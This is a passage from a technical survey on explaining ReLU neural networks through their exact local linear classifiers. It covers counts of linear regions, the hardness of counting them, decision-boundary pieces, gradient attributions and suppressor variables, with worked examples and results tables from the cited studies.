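This reply is convincing for a credit model, because the Austrian phone customer would learn much more from weights on named data than from a cluster of hidden activations.

It is much less convincing for images. A pixel's position, such as "row 12, column 9", hardly explains anything. To explain their networks, Chu and colleagues looked at pictures of the weights and wrote about collars, heels and shoulders. They gave these labels to patterns of pixels themselves, and checked the labels no more carefully than Black and colleagues checked theirs.

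Nor does exactness require weights on the raw inputs. The closed form can start from any hidden layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, the class scores in its region are exactly

$$W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(l+1)}W^{(l+1)}\,h^{(l)} + \text{a constant}$$

This is the formula for $\hat W$ without the factors from the first $l$ layers. Lam, Chu and colleagues did something similar when they drew their boundaries in a hidden layer. So one can describe a decision in terms of hidden features and still keep the exact weights, but the names given to those features remain guesses.

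## How many regions there are and whether neighbouring regions agree

Exact weights, whether on pixels or hidden features, describe one region at a time. A set of local classifiers can explain a network's overall behaviour only if each region holds many inputs, or if neighbouring regions have weights similar enough for one classifier to replace several. Neither condition follows from the algebra. The clothing networks of Chu and colleagues had a few dozen occupied regions for 8,000 images, while the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues had 7,423 for about 7,900 borrowers.

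### The largest possible number of regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's boundary is a hyperplane, so the regions are the pieces into which the hyperplanes cut the input space. With two inputs the hyperplanes are lines. A new line that crosses $k$ earlier lines at separate points passes through $k + 1$ existing pieces and splits each in two. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 pieces. For $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the maximum is

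$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ of the $n$ neurons. Networks normally reach this maximum, because hyperplanes with random weights and biases almost never run parallel or meet in special ways. Gaines and Bi trained one-layer networks with four inputs and found exactly 163 regions with 8 neurons and 2,517 with 16, as the formula predicts.

Further layers can multiply the count by folding the input. Two neurons are enough to fold a line:

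$$t(x) = 2\max(0,\, x) - 4\max(0,\, x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $t$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each value of $t$ below 1 comes from two values of $x$, so whatever the next layer does to $t$ happens twice along the original line, the second time in mirror image. Each further fold doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in all, make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while 20 neurons in a single layer make at most 21.

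Guido Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and many researchers took this as a reason deep networks are so capable. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, states that the number of regions grows this way if every layer splits every existing region into at least $C$ parts, since $L$ layers then make at least $C^L$ regions.

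### The usual number of regions

Folding requires layers to fit together precisely, and ordinary networks seem to do little of it. Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that the typical number of regions is far below the maximum. According to a summary in *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), they found that with standard random weights, the number of pieces along a straight line grows roughly in proportion to the total number of neurons.

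Gaines and Bi found the same thing in networks trained to classify points from three clusters, where they listed every region. The table gives their average counts for networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer. It also gives the one-layer formula's result for the same total number of neurons, and the number of regions that folding could produce. Sixteen neurons can fold each of the four inputs into four pieces, which multiplies the count by 4⁴, or 256, for every layer before the last.

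| Hidden layers | Neurons | Regions found | One layer with as many neurons | Possible by folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| 3 | 48 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | about 165 million |
| 4 | 64 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | about 42 billion |

The networks had about as many regions as one-layer networks with the same number of neurons. The difference was larger with five inputs, where the four-layer networks averaged 5.0 million regions and the one-layer formula gives 8.3 million.

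Qi and colleagues found that it is also hard to train networks to produce many pieces when a task needs them. They prove that a ReLU network with layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ neurons has at most $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots(n_L+1)$ linear pieces along a straight line. By this bound, a three-layer network might need only five neurons to reproduce a function with 16 pieces. But the smallest networks that did so in at least two of three attempts had 144 neurons, and no network succeeded with 24 pieces, even with 192 neurons, the largest size tested.

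A number of regions far below the maximum can still be enormous. If a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the one-layer formula gives $2^n$ regions, so every on-off combination occurs. The first layer of the network in the OpenAPI experiments had 256 neurons and 784 pixels as inputs, so that layer alone would normally make about $10^{77}$ regions. Nobody can list all the regions of an image classifier, even one with typical weights.

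### The difficulty of counting

No one knows a fast way to count regions exactly, even for one hidden layer. The formula is correct only if the hyperplanes don't meet in special ways. Stargalla and colleagues prove that without that assumption, counting regions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof relies on earlier work about hyperplanes. A small example shows why special cases matter. Suppose three neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_1 - x_3$, so each is on if the first of its two numbers is larger. The formula allows eight regions, but only six occur, one for each order of the three numbers. The other two combinations are contradictory. For example, $x_1$ cannot be smaller than $x_3$ if $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and $x_2$ is larger than $x_3$. With many inputs and an arbitrary list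 of pairs to compare, counting the consistent combinations is #P-hard.

Deciding whether a network's function has more than one linear region is already NP-complete with two hidden layers. Here, regions are distinguished by the function itself. For activation regions the question is trivial, since a single first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight creates two. Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula with $d$ yes-or-no variables into a network with $d$ inputs. The network outputs zero everywhere except in small bumps around the corners of a cube that correspond to solutions of the formula. If the formula has no solutions, the function is zero everywhere, but confirming this requires ruling out a bump at each of the $2^d$ corners.

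This matters for anyone who suspects that a network is really a linear classifier, as the credit network nearly was. Two inputs with different local weights prove that it isn't, but no fast general procedure can prove that it is, unless P = NP. It also isn't always possible to check quickly whether a simplified network computes the same function as the original, because that problem is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers. With three hidden layers, even a rough count of the regions is infeasible in the worst case, since a fast algorithm could not reliably distinguish a network with one linear region from a network with more than $2^d$.

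The regions of a particular network can be easier to count. Gaines and Bi start in one region and solve a linear program for each neuron to find which of the region's edges they can cross, then repeat this in every new region. They listed millions of regions this way for their small networks. But for a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden neurons that predicted Californian house prices, they stopped the search at 8 million regions, before the list was complete.

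### Harder tasks and training without labels

Qi and colleagues tested whether a harder task makes a network use more regions. They trained a network on random points in a square, each with a random label, so that it could only memorise them, and they made the task harder by adding points. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 1,150 regions in the square before training. The table shows averages over five runs after 50,000 passes through the data.

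| Training points | Regions after training |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

As the number of points grew, the network used more regions at first, but then the number of regions fell sharply. With 10,000 points, it had only 41 regions, each holding about 244 points on average. It had also learned almost nothing and failed to form a useful decision boundary, so its short list of classifiers was of little use. With 200 points, at least 92% of the regions were empty.

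The collapse depends partly on the training algorithm. With 5,000 points, switching from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent raised the number of regions after 10,000 passes from 452 to 962. The collapse was also milder with three inputs, where a network of the same size kept 6,163 of its original 12,657 regions after 100 passes through 100,000 points. Because the labels were random, the results may not carry over to difficult tasks whose labels follow a pattern.

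Self-supervised training also appears to produce fewer regions. It alters each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and trains the network without labels to represent the altered versions alike. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared it with ordinary training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the same main network for every method on each dataset. They counted regions on a flat slice of the input space through three images from different classes. Among the self-supervised methods, SimCLR and MoCo also push representations of different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not.

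| Training method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the accuracy as comparable, but the self-supervised networks were less accurate in every case. Their fairest comparison is with a method that uses labels to pull images of the same class together. At one stage of training, the network trained this way had 7,200 regions and 83.7% accuracy on MNIST, and SimCLR reached about the same accuracy with 4,297 regions. They also suggest that region measurements can indicate how good a representation is. MoCo's results count against the simple idea that more regions mean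 a better representation, since it had about twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and was 17 percentage points less accurate.

The regions had similar shapes under all the methods. They averaged about 3.5 sides, which fits Gaines and Bi's theorem that regions in a plane have at most four sides on average. Their bounding boxes were typically about two-thirds as wide as they were long. The regions differed mainly in size. On MNIST, SimCLR's regions had nearly three times the area of the ordinary classifier's.

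A very low region count was a sign of failure here too. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that keeps it from representing every image alike, the network lost about 95% of its regions within 150 training steps.

### Regions with data and regions on the decision boundary

A slice through three photographs consists mostly of blends that don't look like real photographs, so these counts measure how finely a network divides the space between images. To find out how many images share an explanation, one has to count the regions that real inputs occupy instead, and there can't be more of these than there are inputs. In the house-price network, the 10,000 training records that Gaines and Bi sampled could occupy at most one in 800 of the regions they found.

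Gaines and Bi also found that regions containing data extended to infinity more often than other regions did in two image-classification networks, where they studied only the last few layers. In the house-price network, regions containing data did so less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier's complexity is concentrated between classes, where the decision boundary has to be, and that much of the data lies in the outer regions. If so, many inputs lie in regions that no decision boundary crosses.

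Someone who only wants to know how a network labels inputs can look at just the regions that the decision boundary crosses. In the three-neuron network, the boundary crosses three of the seven regions. For two classes, each region that the boundary crosses contains one flat piece of it. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, developed a way to count these pieces exactly.

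Their method writes the network's score as $F - G$, where $F$ and $G$ are each the largest of several linear functions, so the boundary is where $F = G$. They plot every linear function $ax + b$ as a point $(a, b)$ and draw the upper edge of the convex hull of these points. Each segment of this edge that joins a point from $F$ to a point from $G$ corresponds to one piece of the boundary.

For example, the score $|x| - 1$ has $F = \max(-x, x)$ and $G = 1$. The points from $F$ are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the point from $G$ is (0, 1). The upper edge runs from (−1, 0) up to (0, 1) and down to (1, 0). Both segments join a point from $F$ to the point from $G$, so the boundary has two pieces, the points $x = -1$ and $x = 1$.

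Piwek and colleagues applied this to networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, trained to separate two interlocking spirals in a plane. They compared ordinary training with two methods meant to make networks robust. One adds random noise to the training points, and the other, adversarial training, shifts each point slightly in the direction most likely to mislead the network. The table gives averages over ten runs.

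| Training | Boundary pieces | All regions | Test accuracy | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% | 20 |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 283 |
| With noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 322 |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 356 |

Ordinary training reduced the total number of regions by a fifth, but the decision boundary crossed four times as many regions as before. The total is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a network's decisions are. Adversarial training then gave a simpler boundary and higher accuracy.

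The boundary involved only about a fifth of the regions, which helps the argument by Dong and colleagues that the decision boundary is the complete explanation of a classifier. But 259 pieces is still a lot for 60 neurons and two inputs. A person can take in the spirals because they fit in a picture, unlike the boundary of a credit model with 35 features. Piwek and colleagues concede that their method is impractical for large networks, and that a count of pieces ignores how long the pieces are and how they are arranged.

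### How much the weights change at an edge

A long list of regions would matter less if neighbouring classifiers were almost the same. The number of regions is a poor guide to this, as two functions with 1,024 pieces each show. The first joins evenly spaced points on the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1. Its slope changes by only about 0.002 from one piece to the next, so a reader could merge dozens of pieces with little loss. The second is the line folded ten times, whose slope alternates between +1,024 and −1,024, so the explanation reverses from each piece to the next.

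What happens at an edge depends on the neuron that switches there. Suppose that neuron $i$ in layer $l$ turns on and no other neuron changes state. In the closed form, only one diagonal entry changes, from 0 to 1, so the new weights minus the old ones are

$$\hat W_{\text{on}} - \hat W_{\text{off}} = u\,v^{\top}, \qquad u = W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}\cdots W^{(l+1)}e_i$$

Here $e_i$ picks out neuron $i$. The list $v$ contains the neuron's region-boundary features, and each entry of $u$ measures how strongly the neuron's output affects one class's score. The change is a rank-one term because each of its rows is a multiple of $v$. For the choice between classes $c$ and $c'$, the weights change by $(u_c - u_{c'})\,v$, so a neuron that affects both scores equally makes no difference to that choice.

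Grillo and Montúfar prove a formula which implies that the size of the whole change is the length of $u$ times the length of $v$. Rescaling a neuron's weights leaves this product unchanged, so it can be compared between neurons, unlike the region-boundary features alone. Grillo and Montúfar also show that, for almost all weights, the change is zero only if all the neurons in some layer are off at the edge. Neighbouring regions therefore almost never agree exactly.

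When $h_2$ turns on in the three-neuron network, the weights change from (−1, +1) to (−3, −1), with $u = -2$ and $v = (1, 1)$. The change, (−2, −2), is twice as long as the original weight vector, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is only 0.45.

The edges of later neurons turn in the same way. Huang shows that when a neuron switches, the region-boundary features of a later neuron change by a multiple of the switched neuron's features. For example, when $h_2$ turns on, the features of $h_3$ go from (1, −1) to (3, 1), a change of 2 times $h_2$'s features (1, 1).

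Within a region, the distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is the absolute value of the neuron's weighted sum divided by the length of $v$. Wei and colleagues use this formula in their work on adding regions near the data. At (2.5, 0.5), the distances are 1.41 for $h_1$, 0.71 for $h_2$ and 0.95 for $h_3$. The input can therefore move up to 0.71 in any direction before its explanation changes, and the nearest change is the large one at $h_2$'s boundary.

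Over longer distances the rank-one terms add up. In the largest networks for which Gaines and Bi listed every region, with four layers of 16 neurons, the two regions furthest apart were only about 76 edges apart with four inputs. With five inputs the distance was about 71, although there were eight times as many regions. Any two of the hundreds of thousands of classifiers in the four-input network therefore differ by at most about 76 single-neuron changes. Distant regions can have similar weights if those changes largely cancel, but even a few changes in the same direction can reverse the weights.

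### Evidence from nearby inputs and robust training

There is little direct evidence about how much the weights change between neighbouring regions in trained networks. In the ten-neuron networks of Chu and colleagues, about half the images had the same weights as their nearest neighbour. In the larger network of the OpenAPI experiments, the box around an image typically had to shrink to less than one grey level before all the sampled points had the same weights, which suggests that the edges of regions lie very close to real images. However, OpenAPI rejects a box if the weights change at all, so its results don't show whether the changes were large enough for a person to notice.

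Robust training makes a network's decisions less sensitive to small changes in the input, but the spiral experiments only partly support the idea that it also makes neighbouring explanations agree. Adversarial training removed about a third of the regions, so an input can usually move further before it meets an edge. But the sum of the squared weights rose by about a quarter, and the change in slope at an edge is a product of weights, so the slope may have changed more at the remaining edges. Piwek and colleagues counted the regions but did not measure how much their slopes differed.

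Lee and colleagues targeted the explanations more directly by training networks to keep their derivatives stable over larger areas. This enlarges the area where an explanation holds exactly, but the explanation's weights can still jump at the edge. To make neighbouring regions agree, training would also have to penalise large values of $u v^{\top}$ at the edges near the data.

### A test for a particular network

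For a given network, the most useful measurement is how the weights differ between pairs of real inputs that the network did not see in training. Let $D(x)$ be the difference between the weights of the predicted class and the runner-up at input $x$, and let $D(x')$ be the difference for the same two classes at a nearby input $x'$. The relative change is

$$r(x, x') = \frac{\lVert D(x') - D(x) \rVert}{\lVert D(x) \rVert}$$

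Dividing by the length of $D(x)$ matters because a network with larger weights overall also has larger changes. If $D(x)$ is zero, as in the flat regions of the three-neuron network, the ratio is undefined, so one should report those inputs separately.

One would plot $r$ against the distance between the inputs. If $r$ stays near zero out to the distance that usually separates similar cases, a local classifier describes a whole neighbourhood of inputs, even if nearly every input has its own region. If $r$ is already large for the closest pairs, only inputs in the same region can share an explanation, so how widely an explanation applies depends on how many real inputs its region contains.

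Local classifiers with similar weights can still give different labels close to the decision boundary, so it is also worth checking whether the classifier for $x$ gives the network's label at $x'$. In the three-neuron network, the local classifier at (2, −2) is $3 - x_1 + x_2$. At (2, 2) it gives a score of 3, but the network's score is −1, so the explanation for the first input is wrong for the second.

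Both checks take little compute and don't require counting the regions. For 10,000 inputs and a two-class network, they need one forward pass and one gradient computation per input, followed by simple arithmetic for each pair.

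## What the weights of a local classifier do and do not show

A local classifier's weights show exactly how small changes to an input affect the network's output. Most people who ask for an explanation want to know something else, such as what would change the decision or whether a feature is related to the class.

### Decision features are gradients

The decision features of Chu and colleagues are the gradients of the class scores. Simonyan and colleagues had mapped the sizes of these gradients in 2013, so any objection to reading the gradients as reasons applies to both methods.

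Cong and colleagues nevertheless criticise gradient methods for giving different weights to inputs in the same region. This is true of the gradient of the probability. With two classes and a score of $s$, the probability of the positive class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,w$$

In the three-neuron network, (2.5, 0.5) and (3, 0) lie in the same region, where the local classifier has weights (−3, −1). Their scores are −1 and −2, so their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12. The gradient of the probability is the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which gives (−0.59, −0.20) and (−0.31, −0.10). These gradients have the same direction but different sizes. As the network becomes more certain, $p(1-p)$ approaches zero, and so does the gradient.

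With more than two classes, the direction can change too:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\,(w_c - w_j)$$

The derivative of a class's probability with respect to a feature is a sum of the pairwise weight differences, in which more probable alternative classes count for more. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-way review classifier, the exclamation mark's weight for "negative" is 0.4 lower than its weight for "positive" and 8.4 higher than its weight for "neutral". If the probabilities of negative, positive and neutral are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the derivative for "negative" is +0.34. If they are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, it is −0.06, although the classifier's weights haven't changed.

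Taking the gradient of $\ln(p_c/p_{c'})$ removes both effects. Cong and colleagues themselves note that it equals the pairwise decision features exactly.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods gave noticeably different results for scores and for probabilities, and that scores were better for locating the relevant part of an image. But *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* shows, on the image classifier VGG19, that someone can tamper with a single class's scores without changing any probability. Afterward, heatmaps based on scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while those based on probabilities stayed the same. Using the difference between two classes' scores avoids both problems.

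Another reason to prefer differences is that subtracting one class's weights from another's removes whatever the two classes share. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* treats each class's score as an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how common an image is within that class. On this reading, the gradient shows what would make an image more typical of the class, which may not be what distinguishes the class from others. In experiments on small colour photographs, training that brought these estimates closer to the real data made the gradients clearer, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. The recognisable heels and collars that Chu and colleagues found may therefore partly show what boots and coats look like.

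The exact approach adds two things to the weights, which are not themselves new. OpenBox describes the region in which the weights hold, and OpenAPI guarantees that, in exact arithmetic, the weights it recovers from the outputs are correct.

### When the nearest boundary lies in another region

Chu and colleagues define an interpretation by the decision boundary, but the weights at an input may not describe any part of the boundary near that input. In the three-neuron network, the input (4, −1) has a score of −4 and weights of (−3, −1). The nearest point where the local classifier's score is zero is (2.8, −1.4). But that point is in another region, and the network's score at that point is −1.2, so the class has not changed.

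Even when a local classifier's line is a real piece of the boundary, another piece may be closer to the input. At (1.9, 0), the local classifier has weights (−1, +1) and its piece is 0.78 away, but a piece with weights (−3, −1) is only 0.41 away. Raising $x_2$ therefore moves the output toward the positive class at the input but away from it at the nearest boundary.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, suggest that this problem is common in real networks. They point out that attacks on image classifiers usually work better when they take many steps, recomputing the gradient after each, than when they take one large step. If the first gradient pointed to the nearest boundary, recomputing it would not help much.

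Their remedy is to find the nearest input that the network classifies differently and use the gradient there. At (0, 0), the decision features are both zero, so the local weights give no explanation. The nearest boundary point is (1.5, −1.5), where the weights are (−1, +1), so the decision would change soonest if $x_1$ rose and $x_2$ fell by the same amount.

However, the nearest piece may be only slightly nearer than the next. From (0, 0), the distance to the nearest piece is 2.12, while another piece, with weights (−3, −1), is 2.21 away. The sign for $x_2$ depends on that small difference. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which averages the gradients along the straight line from the boundary point $x'$ to the input $x$:

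$$\text{contribution of feature } i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial x_i} \text{ along the line}$$

Along the line from (1.5, −1.5) to (0, 0), the weights are (−1, +1) for two-thirds of the length and zero for the rest. Their average is (−2/3, +2/3), so each feature contributes 1, and together they account for the score of 2.

The idea of explaining a classifier by its boundary is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, Chulhee Lee and David Landgrebe developed decision boundary feature extraction to reduce the number of features that a classifier needs. They took many points on the boundary, found the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to it at each, and averaged the matrices $n n^{\top}$. Opposite directions don't cancel in this average, because $n$ and $-n$ give the same matrix. The main directions of the averaged matrix are the combinations of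 features that matter to the decision, and one can discard any direction in which movement never changes the decision. Their method summarises the whole boundary, whereas Wang and colleagues explain one input at a time.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) treats finding the nearest boundary point as a geometry problem. In the networks it studies, whose activation functions are powers such as $t^2$, the shortest step to the boundary is parallel to the difference between the two classes' gradients at the point where the step ends. The weights at that point therefore give the direction of the smallest change that reaches a tie. This can fail in a ReLU network, because its boundary has corners. From (4, −1), the nearest boundary point is the corner (2.5, −0.5), where two pieces with different weights meet, and the shortest step is parallel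 to neither set of weights.

Finding the exact nearest point on the decision boundary is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks, so Wang and colleagues ran several attack methods and kept the closest misclassified image they found. A closer piece of the boundary may exist, so their explanations lack the guarantee that made decision features attractive.

The methods were tested on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by measuring what share of each explanation fell inside a box that people drew around the object. The test used two networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

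| Method | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary found | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Average from that boundary to the input | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Average from a fixed starting image | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Moving to the boundary made no difference by itself, but averaging helped. However, a box around the object is a doubtful standard, because a correct explanation should fall outside the box if the network relies on the background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect.

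The local weights are a good guide to the boundary when the boundary is close and the gradient changes slowly. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the weights at the input and at the nearest boundary differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance from the input to that boundary. On ImageNet, the average difference was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the adversarially trained one. Some of that drop may reflect smaller gradients, which adversarial training tends to produce.

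### Why exact weights mispredict large changes

A local classifier can also mispredict the effect of a large change in a feature. At (3, 0), the local score is $7 - 3x_1 - x_2$. The table shows what happens as $x_1$ falls to zero.

| $x_1$ (with $x_2 = 0$) | Local classifier from (3, 0) | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 |

The local classifier is exact until $x_1$ falls to 2, where $h_2$ switches off. The weight of $x_1$ then changes from −3 to −1, and at $x_1 = 1$ the weight becomes zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero therefore raises the score by 4, whereas the local weights predict a rise of 9.

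Here the predicted class is correct. At (3, −2), the weight of $x_2$ is +1, so raising $x_2$ to zero should raise the score from −2 to 0. Instead, the score rises to −1 and then falls back to −2. The local weights make $x_2$ look important even though setting it to zero leaves the score unchanged.

Feature-removal tests blank out features, which is a large change that can move the input outside the region where the weights are guaranteed to hold. An exact explanation can therefore do badly on such a test without being wrong about the network, and an inexact one can do well.

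This affects how to interpret the earlier results in favour of exact weights. Chu and colleagues ran their removal test on the networks with non-negative, sparse weights, where one region held almost all the images. Local weights therefore had a good chance of predicting the effects of large changes, and the result is weak evidence about networks with many occupied regions. Cong and colleagues used a network with far more regions and set up to 200 of an image's 784 pixels to black or white, which almost certainly took the image out of its region. OpenAPI still did better than the other methods most of the time. Exactness alone cannot explain this, which suggests that the weights of nearby regions were similar enough to rank the pixels usefully.

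To account for a large change exactly, we have to follow it through every region it crosses. Between (0, 0) and (3, 0), the weight of $x_1$ is 0 for a third of the way, −1 for a third and −3 for a third. The average weight, −4/3, times the change of 3 gives −4, which is the true difference in score. This calculation is Integrated Gradients, an existing method that averages gradients between a chosen starting point and the input. Cong and colleagues object that it brings in the gradients of unrelated inputs, but the inputs along the way are the relevant ones if we are asking what happens when $x_1$ goes to zero.

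The answer then depends on the starting point. Wang and colleagues show that starting from a black image gives a black dog's pixels little credit for the classification "dog", because they hardly differ from that image. Starting from a white image gives them much more. Decision features don't require this choice, but they answer a narrower question.

### Features that only correct other features

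The next difficulty arises even with a single linear classifier. Suppose that $y$ is the quantity to predict, $n$ is unrelated noise, and the two features are

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers $y$ exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). These weights make the two features look equally important, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. The same can happen in any region of a ReLU network.

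Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no connection with it. From these figures one can work out the best possible classifier, which is linear:

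$$\text{score} = 0.4\,G - 0.16\,C - 43.7$$

The negative weight on carbohydrate is correct. For a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is above 99% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate and below 1% if the patient ate 100, because a large breakfast would explain the high reading. The weight does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that many explanation methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, give importance to suppressors. Gradient methods do so because they return the weights when the model is linear. An unrelated feature can have the largest weight. If the noise in $x_1$ is ten times as large as the noise in $x_2$, and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for $x_2$ is nine times the size of the weight for $x_1$.

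Removal tests don't reveal this problem. Without $x_2$, the model can't subtract the noise and makes more errors, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ highly scores well. Checking weights for discrimination is risky for the same reason. If a hiring test favours one group for reasons unrelated to job performance, a model may need a weight on group membership to cancel that advantage. An auditor who had that weight removed would make the decisions less fair.

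In 2014, Haufe and other researchers proposed a correction for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe it for the two-feature case. Since the output is $y$, the covariances are

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, y) = \operatorname{Var}(y), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_2, y) = 0$$

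The noise feature now gets a value of zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to non-linear models with PatternLocal. It starts with a local linear explanation, such as one from LIME or the gradient, and computes the covariances from training examples near the input, giving closer examples more weight.

The tests of PatternLocal used synthetic images in which a small shape determined the class, so the correct pixels were known. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was smooth, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which do not use the model. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each input. In the FICO credit network, most borrowers were the only ones in their regions, so a covariance could not be estimated from one region alone.

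### Explaining the model or the data

A defender of exact weights can reply that the weights are meant to explain the model, not the data. The diabetes classifier lowers its estimate when breakfast was larger, and a doctor who wants to check the classifier needs to know that. An explanation that gave carbohydrate zero importance would omit it.

This reply is correct, and it answers the objection that the weights are wrong. Gjølbye and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They compute covariances with the model's output because using the true labels would explain "the task, not the model".

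The stricter standard that some critics prefer can also miss features that matter only in combination. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the target, and Haufe and colleagues treat such a relation as necessary for importance. But in the XOR problem, with all four cases equally common, neither input alone is related to the answer, although the two together determine it. A method that strictly obeyed the condition would call both inputs unimportant. Martin and Haufe recognise that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their own method considers features together, but it is based on what would happen if someone set the other features' values rather than merely observed them. This gives breakfast zero importance in the diabetes example, but it requires knowing what causes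 what, which the model's weights cannot show.

Haufe and colleagues answer the defender by pointing to what people use explanations for. Developers want to find faults, scientists to discover causes, and customers to learn what to change. All of these require knowledge of the data as well as the model. The Austrian phone customer might learn from the exact weights that a different entry in one field would have produced a better credit rating. If that field is a suppressor, changing it would improve the rating without making the customer more likely to pay.

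Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find faults in classifiers, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explanations can be trusted to reveal such faults. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of each, and a third version had no watermarks.

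The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Yet all five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in every case, even for networks that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had indicated the class in training explained at most 3%.

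The experiment did not include plain gradients, so it is only indirect evidence against decision features. Some of the methods it tested multiply gradients by pixel values, which by itself makes bright areas stand out. The watermark received much less importance when the researchers encoded bright areas as small numbers. Exact weights do not have this fault, but they cannot show on their own whether a network uses a feature as a clue to the class or only corrects for it. They would need to be compared with other evidence, such as accuracy on pictures without the watermark.

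The same caution applies when a bank checks whether each weight has the sign it expects. A surprising sign may mean that the network has learned something false, or that it is using one feature to correct for another, as the diabetes classifier does. Because the weight is the same in both cases, the bank has to look at how the features vary together among real borrowers to tell them apart.

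## Exact local descriptions of larger networks and language models

The exact classifier for a single input is easy to compute, even in a network with far too many linear regions to list. Describing many inputs exactly at once is much harder. Some researchers get exact results by studying only a line or a flat slice of the input space. Language models have smooth components and therefore no linear regions, and exact descriptions of them cover one input at a time.

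### Following a network along a line

ExactLine, an algorithm that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, cuts the straight line between two inputs into the segments on which a network is linear. Along the line, the weighted sum of each first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate. If the sum is $q$ at the start and $r$ at the end, it passes zero after a fraction

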